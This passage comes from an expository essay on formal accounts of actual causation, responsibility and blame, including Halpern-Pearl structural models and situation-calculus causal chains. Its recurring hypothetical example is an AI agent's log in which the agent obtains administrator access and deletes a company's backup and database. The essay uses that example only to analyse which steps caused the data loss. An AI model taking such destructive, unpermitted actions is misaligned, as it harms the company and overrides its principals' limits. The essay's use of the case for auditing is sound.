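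Halpern and the philosopher Christopher Hitchcock handled such cases by ranking possible situations by how normal they are, though some situations cannot be compared. A change counts as evidence of causation only if it leads to a situation at least as normal as the actual one. A situation with poison and no antidote contradicts the story and is less normal than the actual one, so the antidote does not count as a cause. The same rule explains why people blame a patient's own doctor for a missed treatment, but not the 99 other doctors in the hospital who also did not treat the patient.

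### Degrees of responsibility

The definitions so far give a yes-or-no answer. Chockler and Halpern's *Responsibility and Blame* extends the 2001 version to assign a degree of responsibility. If X = x is not a cause of the effect, its degree is 0. If it is a cause, its degree is 1/(k+1), where k is the smallest number of changes to other variables needed before the effect depends on X by the but-for test.

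Suppose a candidate wins an election by 11 votes to 0. Five voters would have to switch, making the result 6 to 5, before any remaining supporter could change the outcome by switching too. Each supporter's degree of responsibility is therefore 1/6. If the result is 6 to 5 to begin with, no other vote has to switch, and each of the six supporters has degree 1.

In the six-step log, steps 3, 4 and 6 each have degree 1 and the others have degree 0. Each of two redundant erasure marks has degree 1/2, and each of ten would have degree 1/10. The degrees of the six winning voters in the 6 to 5 election add up to 6, so degrees are not shares of a fixed total.

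The degree can depend on which situations the modeller allows, as well as on the log. Freezing BH at 0 gives Suzy's throw degree 1, because 0 is BH's actual value. But this test requires a situation in which Billy throws accurately, nobody else's rock is in the way, and he still misses. If the modeller rules this out as unreasonable, the only way to make Suzy's throw matter is to suppose that Billy does not throw, and her degree falls to 1/2. Step 6, which destroyed the database in the seven-step log, has degree 1 or 1/2 for the same reason, so a wipe that destroyed nothing can halve its responsibility.

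Chockler and Halpern acknowledge that "degree of criticality" might have been a better name than "degree of responsibility". A voter in a 1 to 0 election and a voter on the winning side of a 100 to 99 election both have degree of responsibility 1, although the second may feel less responsible. If one person dumps 900 pounds of garbage on a porch and another dumps 100, and the porch collapses only under the combined load, both have the same degree. They suggest giving the variables weights to distinguish such cases. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* adds other options, including a degree that halves with each extra change, and cites some experimental evidence that people assign responsibility in roughly this way.

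The law often does not reduce a defendant's responsibility because somebody else also caused the injury. Chockler and Halpern cite this principle from American tort law. If Suzy and Billy break a $100 bottle together and Billy has no money, its owner can recover the full $100 from Suzy. Their degree of responsibility also leaves out intentions and the alternatives open to the agent, although Chockler and Halpern think that moral questions require both. Sander Beckers later gave a separate formal account of moral responsibility. Researchers have since used the degree in audits of AI agents, where its value still depends on modelling choices.

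### Blame

The degree of responsibility assumes that all the facts are known. Chockler and Halpern's degree of blame instead depends on what the agent believed before acting. It is the action's expected degree of responsibility, calculated by multiplying the degree of responsibility in each situation the agent considered possible by the probability the agent gave that situation, then adding the results.

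Ten marksmen fire at a prisoner. Only one has live bullets, and none of them knows which. The one with live bullets has a degree of responsibility of 1, and the others have 0. If each thinks all ten are equally likely to have the live bullets, each has a degree of blame of 1/10.

Suppose that before step 6 the agent thinks there is a 90% chance that the hosting provider keeps its own copy of the data. If there is a copy, deleting the database causes no total loss and the agent's degree of responsibility is 0. If there is not, its degree of responsibility is 1, so its degree of blame is 0.1. But if a quick check would have shown that there was no other copy, its degree of blame is 1 relative to the beliefs it should have had. The definition can be applied to either set of beliefs. In *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*, Chockler and Halpern suggest that actual beliefs matter for intent, but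 that the beliefs the agent should have had may be more appropriate for liability.

Calculating blame from beliefs formed after the event gives a third figure. For example, a farmer's insecticide might raise a neighbour's chance of catching a cold from 20% to 30%, where a cold costs $300. Before anyone falls ill, the expected cost of the spraying is $30. If the neighbour then catches a cold, there is a one-third chance that it would not have happened without the spraying, so the farmer's degree of blame is 1/3 and the corresponding damages are $100.

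### The difficulty of computing the answer

Finding the right set of variables to freeze is the hard part of applying the 2015 definition. The number of possible sets doubles with each added variable, so a model with 40 variables has about a trillion. Halpern proved that deciding whether a single variable's value is a cause under this definition is NP-complete. The 2001 and 2005 versions are harder in general, one level higher in the polynomial hierarchy, but the 2001 version is also NP-complete if every variable has only two values, as in the server log. Computing degrees of responsibility is at least as hard as deciding causation, since a degree above 0 shows that something is a cause.

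### Objections and replies

In *Situation Calculus Semantics for Actual Causality* (2018), Batusov and Soutchanski argue that causal models are too coarse because they have no mechanism for change over time. One consequence is that the models do not distinguish passing events from lasting conditions. In the server model, "the agent deletes the backup at step 4" and "the backup is missing after step 4" are both just values of variables and causes of the loss. An investigator who wants a list of actions has to remove the conditions by hand.

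Halpern and Pearl had already shown that a modeller can add time. In one of their models of the rock-throwing case, each moment has its own variables. The bottle is hit at a given moment if someone's rock arrives and the bottle was not already broken. It is broken at that moment if it was broken before or has just been hit, so it stays broken. Halpern gives a similar reply to the complaint that the model of Suzy and Billy seems to build in the order of the hits. The context could decide who hits first, or the variables could carry times, and in his view nothing essential changes.

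This shows that causal models can represent order and duration, but adding them can turn an event that only delays a harm into a cause of it. Halpern and Pearl describe a noise that makes Suzy throw slightly later, though still before Billy. In the model with times, the noise becomes a cause of the bottle's shattering, and the 2015 definition gives the same result. If the noise is removed while the bottle is held unbroken at the moment Suzy's earlier throw would have shattered it, and Billy's rock is still held as missing, the bottle never breaks. By the same reasoning, the routine report at step 5, which delayed the deletion of the database, would become a cause of the loss. Halpern and Pearl avoid this by ruling out situations in which a rock hits the bottle without breaking it.

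A simpler model avoids the problem by using one variable for when the harm happened. In another of their examples, heavy rain in April prevents a forest fire in May, and lightning starts one in June. The rain is a cause of the fire happening in June rather than May, but not of the fire itself. In a model of this kind, the report is likewise a cause of the loss happening when it did, but not of the loss itself. Whether the report caused the harm therefore depends on how the modeller represents time. Batusov and Soutchanski's own solution was to use a logic in which every change comes from a named action. They also translated causal models into this logic.

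The third objection is that the results depend on the chosen model, and some of the examples are hard to dismiss. In one, a machine severs a worker's finger, surgeons reattach it, and a month later it works normally. Halpern and Pearl's definition does not make the accident a cause of the working finger. But suppose the model includes a loan shark who could have been waiting outside to cut off the finger and throw it away, though he wasn't there. The 2005 definition then makes the accident a cause, because it would have kept the worker away from him. The 2015 definition no longer counts the accident as a cause by itself, because it only allows variables to be held fixed at their actual values, and the loan shark was absent.

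The 2015 definition has not removed the dependence, since the same basic definition gives three different answers about steps 1 and 2 of the server log. In the model above, the context fixes every action, and neither step is a cause. Suppose instead that the investigator believes the agent restored the backup only because it had deleted it, and deleted it again only because it had restored it. The equations become R2 = D1 and D4 = R2. Without step 1, the agent would neither restore the backup nor delete it again, so the backup would survive and step 1 is a but-for cause. Step 2 is also a cause, but only if the investigator holds the backup fixed as present after step 2 even though nobody restored it. If the normality ranking excludes that situation, only step 1 is a cause.

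Halpern and Pearl call this dependence "a feature of our model, not a bug", because it moves the argument to which model better describes the world. They make the same reply about a major and a sergeant who shout "Charge!" at once. In the simplest model, both orders cause the soldiers to advance. If the model includes a variable for whether the sergeant's order has any effect when the major also gives one, only the major's order is a cause. In their view, the story is ambiguous and each model represents one of its two meanings. The same would apply to the server that receives two deletion orders and carries out the higher-ranking user's.

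The reply is convincing when the models differ about facts. An investigator can run the agent again to test whether it would have deleted the backup at step 4 without the earlier deletion. The reply is weaker when the models differ about which imagined situations to allow, since no experiment settles that. Halpern and Pearl describe this choice as subjective. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* concedes that normality makes the problem worse, because a modeller can reject any causal claim by ranking the actual situation as more normal than every situation that would support the claim. Halpern answers that the ranking is not arbitrary. Psychologists have found that people judge what is normal by frequency, moral rules and conventions, and the law supplies standards such as the conduct of a reasonable person. For an AI agent, the equivalent might be its written permissions, or what similar agents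 usually do. If agents of this kind normally have administrator access, obtaining it at step 3 is no longer a cause, but deleting the only backup still is.

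## Causes in a history of actions, 2007 to 2018

Several researchers traced this dependence on the modeller to the language of causal models, in which everything is a variable with a value. Hopkins and Pearl compared two stories in *Causality and Counterfactuals in the Situation Calculus*, a workshop paper that became a journal article in 2007. In one, a man blows out a candle that has five minutes of wax left, and an hour later the room is dark. In the other, a man sets an alarm clock. His wife goes to set it for the same time but finds it already set and leaves it alone, and the alarm goes off in the morning.

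Most people would deny that the first man caused the darkness an hour later, because the candle would have burned out by then, but agree that the second man caused the alarm to go off. Yet the equations for the two cases have the same form. The room is dark if the man blows out the candle or the wax runs out, and the wax runs out only if he does not blow. The alarm goes off if the husband or the wife sets it, and she sets it only if he does not. Any definition that uses only the equations must treat the two men alike, and Halpern and Pearl's definition counts both as causes.

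Hopkins and Pearl's explanation is that people apply a stricter but-for test to lasting conditions, such as darkness, than to events, such as an alarm going off. The harm in the seven-step server log is also a lasting condition. The agent destroyed the last copy of the data at step 6. A week later, it is less clear that step 6 is the reason the company has no data, since the wipe would have left it with none anyway.

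Causal models also treat an event and its absence alike. Suppose two assassins shoot a man, either shot would kill him, and a bystander could jump in front of one bullet but does not. In the equations, the bystander's failure to block that bullet is interchangeable with the firing of it, though few people would consider the two equivalent.

### Situations and forced actions

Hopkins and Pearl used the situation calculus, a logic in which every change comes from a named action. The computer scientists John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes proposed it in 1969, and Raymond Reiter later developed the version that causation researchers use. A situation is a sequence of actions that starts from an initial situation, S0, and do(a, s) is the situation that results from performing action a in situation s. After step 2 of the server log, the company has the same files as at the start, but the situation is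 different because the agent has deleted and restored the backup. The order of events is therefore part of the description, so the modeller does not have to build it into the equations.

Hopkins and Pearl added to this logic an ordered list of the actions that might occur. The investigator finds out what happens by going down the list, performing each action whose preconditions hold and skipping the rest. The investigator finds out what would have happened otherwise by deleting some actions and forcing others to happen regardless of their preconditions. In their example, riflemen can shoot a prisoner only after seeing their captain's signal. If the investigator deletes the signal and forces the second rifleman's shot, the first rifleman cannot shoot, but the second does, and the prisoner dies.

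Deleting an action in this way amounts to the strike-out rule used earlier for the server log. Forcing an action is riskier, as Batusov and Soutchanski show with toy blocks. A robot can move one block onto another only if both are clear, meaning that nothing is on top of them. Suppose the investigator ignores this precondition and has the robot put block A on block B, put block C on B as well, and then move C to the table. Under the axiom for being clear, moving C away makes B clear, but A is still on B. The theory now implies both that B is clear and that a block is on top of it, so the answer to whether anything is on B depends on how the investigator words the question.

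The paradox arises because "clear" and "on top of" have separate axioms, which agree only if every action was possible when it happened. A modeller could avoid this instance by defining a clear block as one with nothing on it, but the general risk would remain. In the server log, for example, forcing a restoration after the agent has deleted the database would create a backup copied from nothing.

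Hopkins and Pearl left the definition of actual cause as the next step. Batusov and Soutchanski defined it in 2018, and required every action in the log to have been possible when it occurred.

### Axioms for the server log

A situation calculus description of a domain consists mainly of the initial facts, the preconditions of each action, and one axiom for each fluent, which is a condition that can change. The server log needs three fluents. In situation s, Backup(s) means that the backup exists, Database(s) means that the database exists, and Admin(s) means that the agent has administrator access. In the initial situation, S0, Backup and Database are true and Admin is false.

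Poss(a, s) means that action a is possible in situation s. The preconditions are:

- Poss(deleteDatabase, s) ↔ Admin(s)
- Poss(restoreBackup, s) ↔ not Backup(s) and Database(s)
- Every other action is always possible.

The last line simplifies the original example, in which the agent could delete the backup only if it existed. Restoring that precondition changes the result, as work on reversed actions shows.

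The axioms for change, known as successor state axioms, are:

- Backup(do(a, s)) ↔ a = restoreBackup or (Backup(s) and a ≠ deleteBackup)
- Database(do(a, s)) ↔ Database(s) and a ≠ deleteDatabase
- Admin(do(a, s)) ↔ a = getAccess or Admin(s)

According to the first axiom, the backup exists after an action if the action restored it, or if it existed before and the action did not delete it. Axioms of this form solve the frame problem. Each action leaves almost everything unchanged, and nobody could list everything that sending a report does not affect. Reiter assumed that the axioms include every action that can change a condition, so any other action leaves it as it was.

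Batusov and Soutchanski (2019) point out in *Logical Foundations for Actual Causality* that the rules behind such axioms are general causal claims, like Halpern and Pearl's equations.

### The primary cause

The effect in the server log is "not Backup(s) and not Database(s)". Batusov and Soutchanski's definition looks for the action that made the effect true for good. Let D be the set of axioms, σ the whole log and φ the effect. An action α performed in situation σ′ is the primary cause of φ if

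D ⊨ ¬φ(σ′) ∧ ∀s (do(α, σ′) ⊑ s ⊑ σ → φ(s)),

where ⊑ means "is an earlier stage of, or the same as". In words, the effect was false just before the action, true just after it, and still true after every later action in the log. Khan and colleagues also call this the direct cause. Batusov and Soutchanski regard it as self-evident that such an action is a cause. They argue that the log puts its actions in a fixed order, that each change belongs to one action in that order, and that nothing except an action in the log changes anything.

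In the six-step log, the primary cause is step 6. Adding the disk wipe at step 7 doesn't change this, because the data are already gone and stay gone. Preemption, which the but-for test gets wrong and which led Halpern and Pearl to freeze variables, needs no special treatment here. If a log records that Suzy and Billy throw, that Suzy's rock hits the bottle and that Billy's arrives afterwards, Suzy's hit is the primary cause. But the log has to record the hits. If it recorded only the throws, and the axioms let a throw break the bottle at once, the definition would make the first throw the primary cause, even if the other child's rock arrived first.

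The effect can also be a general statement about objects, which ordinary causal models cannot express. An investigator can ask why no copy of the data exists anywhere without knowing how many copies there were. In Batusov and Soutchanski's example, there are infinitely many blocks. A robot moves block B1 onto B2 and then onto B3, and the effect is that B1 is on some block. They identify the first move as the primary cause, because the effect was already true when the second move happened. I find this less obvious than they do, since at the end of the log B1 is on B3, where the second move put it. They get this result by asking only when the general statement became true, not which fact makes it true at the end.

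### Working back through the log

The primary cause is often the least informative part of the answer. Step 6 destroyed the last copy, but an investigator also wants to know why no other copies were left and how the agent was able to delete this one. Batusov and Soutchanski answer both questions with regression, a method for working out what must be true before an action for a given condition to be true after it. Richard Waldinger introduced regression to artificial intelligence in 1975, and Reiter adapted it to the situation calculus.

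The search for earlier causes repeats three operations:

1. Find the primary cause of the effect.
2. Regress the effect through that action, and add the action's precondition.
3. Treat the result as a new effect, and look for its primary cause in the part of the log before that action.

Each action found after the first is an indirect cause. The primary cause and the indirect causes together form the causal chain. On the server log, the search goes as follows:

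| Effect | Steps searched | Cause found |
|---|---|---|
| not Backup and not Database | 1 to 6 | step 6, delete the database |
| not Backup and Admin | 1 to 5 | step 4, delete the backup |
| Admin | 1 to 3 | step 3, obtain access |
| true | 1 to 2 | none |

The second row comes from the first by replacing each fluent in the effect with the right-hand side of its axiom, with deleteDatabase in place of a. For the backup, this gives "deleteDatabase = restoreBackup or (Backup(s) and deleteDatabase ≠ deleteBackup)", which simplifies to Backup(s) because the equality is false and the inequality is true. For the database, it gives "Database(s) and deleteDatabase ≠ deleteDatabase", which is false. So "not Backup and not Database" holds after step 6 exactly when "not Backup" holds before it. Adding the precondition of step 6, Admin(s), gives the effect in the second row.

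The backup was already missing after step 1, but the agent did not have access then. Both parts of the new effect first hold together after step 4 and still hold after the report at step 5, so step 4 is the cause. Regressing "not Backup" through deleteBackup gives "true", because the backup is gone after that action whatever the state before. Deleting the backup does not affect Admin(s) and has no precondition in this version, so only Admin(s) is left. Step 3 made Admin(s) true, and regressing it through getAccess also gives "true". A statement that holds in every situation has no cause, so the search ends.

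The causal chain is therefore steps 3, 4 and 6. The but-for test and the 2015 definition gave the same three steps for this log, but the chain does not change when the wipe follows. The report at step 5 delayed the loss, but it is not in the chain because it changed none of the conditions that the search looks for.

The chain also helps with the question of why the action that completes the harm should be special. If the agent had deleted the database at step 4 and the backup at step 6, deleting the backup would be the primary cause, but the chain would still contain both deletions and the access. Both deletions are causes in either order, and the order decides only which one is primary.

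A chain can leave out most of the actions in a log. In their 2019 slides, Batusov and Soutchanski describe a circuit that stores one bit and takes in new data on a clock tick if either of two enabling signals is on. The log has eleven actions, and the effect is that the stored bit is on. The chain has four actions: switching on the clock, raising the data signal, raising the first enabling signal, and the tick after that. It leaves out raising the second enabling signal because the circuit was already enabled.

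Khan and Soutchanski's *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Actual Root Causes* reports a program that applies this definition. In tests that included a world of about 20 blocks, the program found causes in less than 0.02 seconds, but it did not handle general statements about objects. The search follows one path backwards through the log, whereas the 2015 definition may require searching through many sets of variables to freeze.

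### Forest fires and the order of events

In the earlier forest fire example, either a dropped match or a lightning strike was enough to start the fire. In another version, both are necessary. Batusov and Soutchanski represent the fire as a separate action, which becomes possible once enough has happened to start it.

Suppose the match falls before the lightning strikes. If both are necessary, the chain contains the match, the lightning and the start of the fire, and it contains the same three in the reverse order. If either is enough, the precondition of the fire is "match or lightning". The match makes that true on its own, so the chain contains only the match and the start of the fire. If the lightning strikes first, it takes the place of the match. Batusov and Soutchanski acknowledge that this dependence on order may look like a limitation. They reply that when a story does not give the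 order, the investigator can go through every order that fits it and collect the causes.

The same result holds for the two erasure marks in the earlier example. If the agent marks the disk in one schedule and then in another, and the midnight program needs only one mark, the chain contains the first mark but not the second. This is a definite answer in a case where Lewis thought people had no firm judgement, and it depends entirely on which mark came first. The order seems a weak reason for treating the marks differently, since both were in place hours before the program ran.

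The order of events also explains how the chain relates to the 2015 definition. Batusov and Soutchanski translate a causal model into the situation calculus by giving each variable an action, get(X, v), which computes its value. The action is possible as soon as the values already computed settle what X must be. Another action, set(X, v), forces a value and so represents an intervention. A model usually allows several orders of computing its variables. They prove two results for finite models without loops:

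- X = v is a cause by itself under the 2015 definition if and only if get(X, v) is in the effect's causal chain for every possible order.
- X = v is part of a cause if and only if get(X, v) is in the chain for at least one order.

When either the match or the lightning is enough to start the forest fire, there are four possible orders of calculation, which need not match the order in which things happened. The match is in the chain for two of them and the lightning for the other two. Neither is in the chain for all four, so neither is a cause by itself, but each is part of a cause, as Halpern found. An actual log has only one order, so the chain can single out the match where the 2015 definition gives only the pair as a cause.

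### Poisoned coffee and a railway switch

Beckers and Vennekens, in *Counterfactual dependency and actual causation in CP-logic and structural models*, argued that Halpern and Pearl's account has difficulty with two types of case. In one, an assassin poisons a victim's coffee, and the victim drinks it and dies. If the assassin had not poisoned the coffee, a backup would have. In the other, which comes from the philosopher Ned Hall, an engineer flips a railway switch and an approaching train takes the left-hand track instead of the right. The tracks rejoin further on, and the train arrives as it would have anyway.

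The same equations can describe both stories. The coffee contains poison if the assassin or the backup acts, and the backup acts only if the assassin does not. The train arrives if it takes the left or the right track, and it takes the right only if the engineer does not flip the switch. But most people count the poisoning as a cause of the death and do not count the flip as a cause of the arrival.

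In Batusov and Soutchanski's version of the coffee story, drinking is possible only if the coffee contains poison, and the log has two actions: the assassin poisons the coffee, and the victim drinks it. Drinking is the primary cause of the death. Regressing the death through drinking and adding the precondition gives "the coffee contains poison", and the assassin made that true. Both actions are in the chain. The backup assassin did nothing, so there is no entry in the log for the definition to consider. (In the 2018 paper, Batusov and Soutchanski report that Beckers and Vennekens denied that the assassin was a cause, but their 2019 slides report the opposite.)

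The log of the train has four actions: the engineer flips the switch, the train passes the first junction, it passes the second junction, and it arrives. Arriving is the primary cause of the train's having arrived. To arrive, the train had to be past the second junction, and to pass that junction it had to be on the left or the right track. Passing the first junction put it on one of them. Regressing "left or right" through that action gives "the switch is set to the left, or it is not", apart from details about where the train was before. This condition is always true, so the flip is not in the causal chain. The train also had to be on the approach to the first junction, but it was there from the start.

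Batusov and Soutchanski argue that separating actions from conditions in the logic resolves the puzzle. The coffee story has two competing actions, while the train story has one action and its absence. An AI agent's log could contain a similar flip. If the agent switches between two equally effective deletion tools before deleting a file, the switch does not cause the deletion.

They also remark that the 2015 definition does not count the flip as a cause in a model with four variables: the switch, the left track, the right track and the arrival. Halpern calculates that it does. If the investigator freezes the unused track as unused and undoes the flip, the train takes neither track and never arrives, so the flip is a cause unless a normality ranking excludes that situation. Their translation of the same four variables agrees with Halpern, because the arrival's value is settled only after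 the left track's, which comes from the switch, so the switch is in the chain whatever the order.

The flip is therefore a cause in a theory translated from the four variables, but not in one that describes the railway directly. The translation computes the value of each track separately, without using the fact that the train must take one of them. The situation calculus gives a modeller better ways to record such facts, but the answer still depends on whether the modeller records them.

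### Effects that do not last

Batusov and Soutchanski call a cause that brings an effect about an achievement cause. They hold that an effect has no achievement cause if it is false at the end of the log. Suppose an engineer recovers the data from the hosting provider an hour after step 6, and the log includes the recovery. "No copy remains" is then false at the end, so on their account no action in the log caused it, though the company was without its data for an hour.

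An investigator can get a cause by ending the log at step 6, or by adding a fluent for "the company has lost all its data at some point", which becomes true at step 6 and stays true whatever happens later. Either change again gives steps 3, 4 and 6 as the causes. The definition does not determine which effect matters, and a company that lost an hour's trade might care about both.

An effect that was true from the start has no cause in the log either. Batusov and Soutchanski attribute it to an unknowable cause hidden by the initial situation. If the company's backup was already missing when the log began, the investigator would need an older log to find out why.

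### The objection from counterfactuals

The definition compares the state before an action with the state after it, not with what would have happened if the agent had not acted. Khan and Soutchanski objected that it therefore lacks a clear connection to the counterfactual tradition or to the regularity tradition of Hume's first definition and Mackie's sets of conditions. They cite experiments indicating that people use counterfactual reasoning when they judge causes. *A Counterfactual Cause in Situation Calculus* repeats the objection and proposes a counterfactual alternative.

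The theorem about the 2015 definition is a partial answer, because that definition is counterfactual and the causal chains match it across all orders of calculation. Khan and Soutchanski gave another partial answer by proving that the same chains follow from their own definition, which they derived partly from counterfactual conditions. Regression also has some counterfactual content. The regressed effect records that deleting the database would not have caused a total loss if the backup had existed just before step 6, but it does not record what the agent would have done next.

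The candle example shows the effect of this omission. The log contains one relevant action, the man blowing out the flame, and the room is dark from then on. His action is the primary cause of the darkness after a minute, and also after an hour, when the wax would have run out long before. Hopkins and Pearl thought this answer wrong, and they left structural equations partly to avoid it. A defender can reply that the man did make the room dark and that nothing afterwards made it light. That reply seems right for an investigator who wants to know who destroyed the data, but it is less satisfactory for one who wants to know how much worse off the company is because of step 6.

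The definition also excludes omissions, because only actions in the log can be causes. A log would not record that the gardener did not water the flowers, or that an operator saw the agent delete the backup at step 4 and failed to stop it before step 6. Batusov and Soutchanski's 2019 slides list the absence of an action as a topic for future work.

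## Reversed actions and lasting effects, 2017 to 2020

Batusov and Soutchanski find causes by searching backwards through a log. In 2020 Khan and Soutchanski instead defined a cause by the properties that any cause must have, and proved that their definition picks out the same actions as the search.

Under this account, a cause must contribute to the effect, and no other cause may have preempted it. The effect must also last, which means that no later action in the log makes it false again. The third requirement matters most for an agent that undoes its own work.

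### The hacked car

Khan and Soutchanski's main example is a car that two hackers can attack. One intercepts the signal of the car's key fob and must be at the same intersection as the car. The other attacks over the air from anywhere, but only if the car lacks the latest security patches. The owner can recover a hacked car, but can install patches only on a car that is not hacked. Once the car is hacked, the hackers can erase its patches. At the start, the car is not hacked and has no patches, and the key-fob hacker is at a different intersection.

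| Step | Action | Car hacked afterwards | Patches afterwards | Part of the cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Over-the-air attack | yes | missing | no |
| 2 | Recover the car | no | missing | no |
| 3 | Install the patches | no | present | no |
| 4 | Drive to the key-fob hacker's intersection | no | present | yes |
| 5 | Key-fob attack | yes | present | yes |
| 6 | Erase the patches | yes | missing | no |
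| 7 | Over-the-air attack | yes | missing | no |

The effect is that some car is hacked. Step 1 made this true, but the recovery at step 2 made it false again. The key-fob attack at step 5 made it true permanently. Step 7 repeated the attack from step 1, but the car was already hacked, so the key-fob attack had preempted it. The drive at step 4 was harmless in itself, but the key-fob attack was impossible without it. The cause is therefore steps 4 and 5, and step 5 achieved the effect.

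Khan and Soutchanski reach this answer through a series of definitions:

- A direct possible contributor is an action that could bring the effect about. Formally, there is some situation σ with D ⊨ executable(σ) ∧ Poss(α, σ) ∧ ¬φ(σ) ∧ φ(do(α, σ)). The action is possible in σ, the effect is false before it and true after it. The log plays no part yet, and both kinds of attack qualify.
- A direct actual contributor is an action that did this in the log. Steps 1 and 5 qualify. Step 7 does not, because the effect was already true.
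- A contributing cause is a direct actual contributor together with the earlier actions that supplied what it needed, traced back as far as possible. The car log contains two, step 1 alone and steps 4 and 5 together.
- An enduring producer is a contributing cause whose effect stays true to the end of the log. Only steps 4 and 5 qualify.

An actual cause is an enduring producer. A log has at most one actual cause for any effect, because only one action can make the effect true for the last time.

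The final effect has to last to the end of the log, but the conditions along the way only have to last until a later action uses them. If the car had driven off at step 6, the drive at step 4 would still be a cause, because the car was in the right place when the key-fob hacker attacked. Likewise, if an agent gave up its administrator access after deleting the database, step 3 would still be a cause of the loss.

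### Removing an action and what it made possible

Khan and Soutchanski had objected that the backward search lacked a counterfactual basis, so they looked for one. They first considered removing an action and checking whether the rest of the log became impossible or the effect disappeared. This test counts too many actions as causes. Suppose the server agent opens a report file and then sends it. It cannot send the file without opening it, so removing the opening makes the rest of the log impossible, and by this test the loss of the data would depend on opening the report.

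Their improved test removes the action and any later actions whose preconditions then fail. The effect depends counterfactually on the action if the effect is false at the end of the remaining sequence. Without the drive at step 4, the key-fob attack cannot happen. The hackers then have no control over the car and cannot erase its patches, so the last over-the-air attack cannot happen either. Only steps 1 to 3 remain, and they leave the car safe. Removing step 1 also removes step 2, because there is nothing to recover, but the remaining steps still end with a hacked car.

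This is close to the strike-out rule used earlier for the server log, and it fails in the same way when there is preemption. Khan and Soutchanski show this with a shorter log, in which nobody installs or erases patches: over-the-air attack, recovery, drive, key-fob attack, over-the-air attack. Without the key-fob attack, the last attack succeeds, so the effect does not depend on the key-fob attack, even though that attack achieved it.

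A condition called weak sufficiency replaced the test. A contributing cause is weakly sufficient if the effect was false just before its final action. In practice, the investigator cuts off the log at that point and does not run the later actions. These include the competing attack, so it cannot take the place of the real cause.

Khan and Soutchanski see an advantage here over Halpern's 2015 definition. In the case of Suzy and Billy, that definition requires supposing that Suzy does not throw and Billy's rock still misses, and they object that the model's own equations rule this out. Cutting the log short never produces such a contradiction, but it also leaves out what would have happened next, which is usually what people asking a counterfactual question want to know.

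Weak sufficiency also rules out no contributing cause, because the definition of a direct contributor already requires the effect to be false just before the action. Even the attack at step 1, which the owner reversed, is weakly sufficient. Only the requirement that the effect lasts rules out that attack.

The main theorem is that a set of actions is an enduring producer exactly when it is the causal chain that Batusov and Soutchanski defined in 2018, so an investigator can compute the cause by regression. Khan and Soutchanski also relate the definition to Mackie's account, in which a cause is a necessary part of one sufficient set among several. The action is the necessary part, the circumstances in which it happened complete its set, and the other sets consist of later actions that would have produced the effect. In the seven-step server log, the disk wipe belongs to one of these other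 sets. Mackie's account left it unclear which set produced the harm when the harm was just that no copy remained. Khan and Soutchanski use the order of the log to identify step 6, rather than the wipe, as the cause.

### When a repair becomes a cause

The cause includes neither the first attack on the car nor the recovery that reversed it. The definition can still include an action that a later one undoes, because the result also depends on what the key-fob attack requires. In Khan and Soutchanski's axioms, a hacker can attack a car that is already hacked. If the key-fob attack worked only on a car that was not hacked, it would depend on the recovery at step 2, which in turn depended on the hack at step 1. The chain would then contain steps 1, 2, 4 and 5, although the harm done at step 1 did not last.

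The original server example has a precondition of this kind, since the agent can delete the backup only if it exists. The earlier search left it out for simplicity. Restoring it means adding one axiom:

Poss(deleteBackup, s) ↔ Backup(s)

The search then runs as follows:

| Effect | Steps searched | Cause found |
|---|---|---|
| not Backup and not Database | 1 to 6 | step 6, delete the database |
| not Backup and Admin | 1 to 5 | step 4, delete the backup |
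| Backup and Admin | 1 to 3 | step 3, obtain access |
| Backup | 1 to 2 | step 2, restore the backup |
| not Backup and Database | 1 | step 1, delete the backup |
| Backup and Database | none left | none, true from the start |

The first two rows are the same as before. Regressing "not Backup" through the deletion at step 4 still gives "true", but the new precondition adds "Backup", because there had to be a backup to delete. "Backup and Admin" first holds after step 3. Regressing it through getAccess leaves only "Backup".

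Step 1 deleted the backup that existed at the start and step 2 restored it, so step 2 is the action that last made "Backup" true. Restoring the backup requires that it is missing and that the database exists, and step 1 made that combination true. For step 1 to do this, the backup and the database both had to exist beforehand. Both existed before the log began, so the search ends.

The chain now consists of steps 1, 2, 3, 4 and 6, leaving out only the routine report. The restoration is therefore a cause of the data loss, although it was the only action in the log that protected the company's data.

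The power-plant case discussed earlier has the same structure. Khan and colleagues count the repair of the cooling system as an indirect cause of the system being out of order, so the chain is the first failure, the repair and the second failure.

The fourth and fifth rows of the table also show the complete search for why the backup existed after step 2. The agent restored the backup and, before that, deleted it. Deleting the backup is therefore a cause of the company having a backup. Critics of Lewis used cases with this structure against his claim that causation is transitive, and the chain has the same problem whenever a repair requires prior damage.

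### Steps that the harm did not need

Under Khan and Soutchanski's first proposition about enduring producers, an investigator who performs only the actions in the chain, in order, from the initial situation brings about the effect. No shorter selection of those actions, kept in the same order, is enough.

Both parts of the proposition can be tested on the server log from the axioms, though Khan and Soutchanski did not do this themselves. Performing steps 1, 2, 3, 4 and 6 is possible and destroys both copies, so the first part holds. But steps 3, 4 and 6 are enough on their own. The agent obtains access, deletes the original backup, which nobody has touched, and deletes the database. Each action is possible when it happens, and no copy remains, so the second part is false for this log.

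The power plant example gives the same result with fewer steps. Its chain has three actions, but a single cooling system failure is enough to put the plant out of order.

The proposition fails when a condition was true at the start, became false and then became true again. The search finds the action that last made the condition true, which is the repair, although the condition would have held if neither the damage nor the repair had happened. The same gap appears in an earlier paper, *Diagnosis as Computing Causal Chains from Event Traces* (Khan and Soutchanski, 2018), which proposed using the chain to explain system failures. Khan and Soutchanski argued that they did not need to require a minimal chain, because each cause is either necessary or contributes to a condition that is necessary. The restoration fits this description, since step 4 needed a backup to delete, but it does not follow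 that the loss needed the restoration.

Their 2018 proof that the chain is sufficient is unaffected. Khan and Soutchanski (2019) added in *Towards A Logical Account of Epistemic Causality* that a chain can be unnecessary, because other events may bring about the effect without it. They were referring to preempted actions outside the chain, whereas in the server log part of the chain itself is unnecessary.

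Stopping the search at the first condition that was already true at the start of the log would fix this example, but only because the agent obtained access after restoring the backup. The search would stop at "Backup" and leave steps 3, 4 and 6. Suppose the agent had instead obtained access first, then deleted, restored and again deleted the backup, and then deleted the database. The search would reach "Backup and Admin", which was false at the start because the agent had no access, so it would continue and include the restoration and the first deletion. Obtaining access, deleting the backup once and deleting the database would have been enough.

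A different definition does not necessarily help. *A Counterfactual Cause in Situation Calculus* always defines the cause as an unbroken series of steps from the start of the log, so for the server log the cause is all six steps, including the report.

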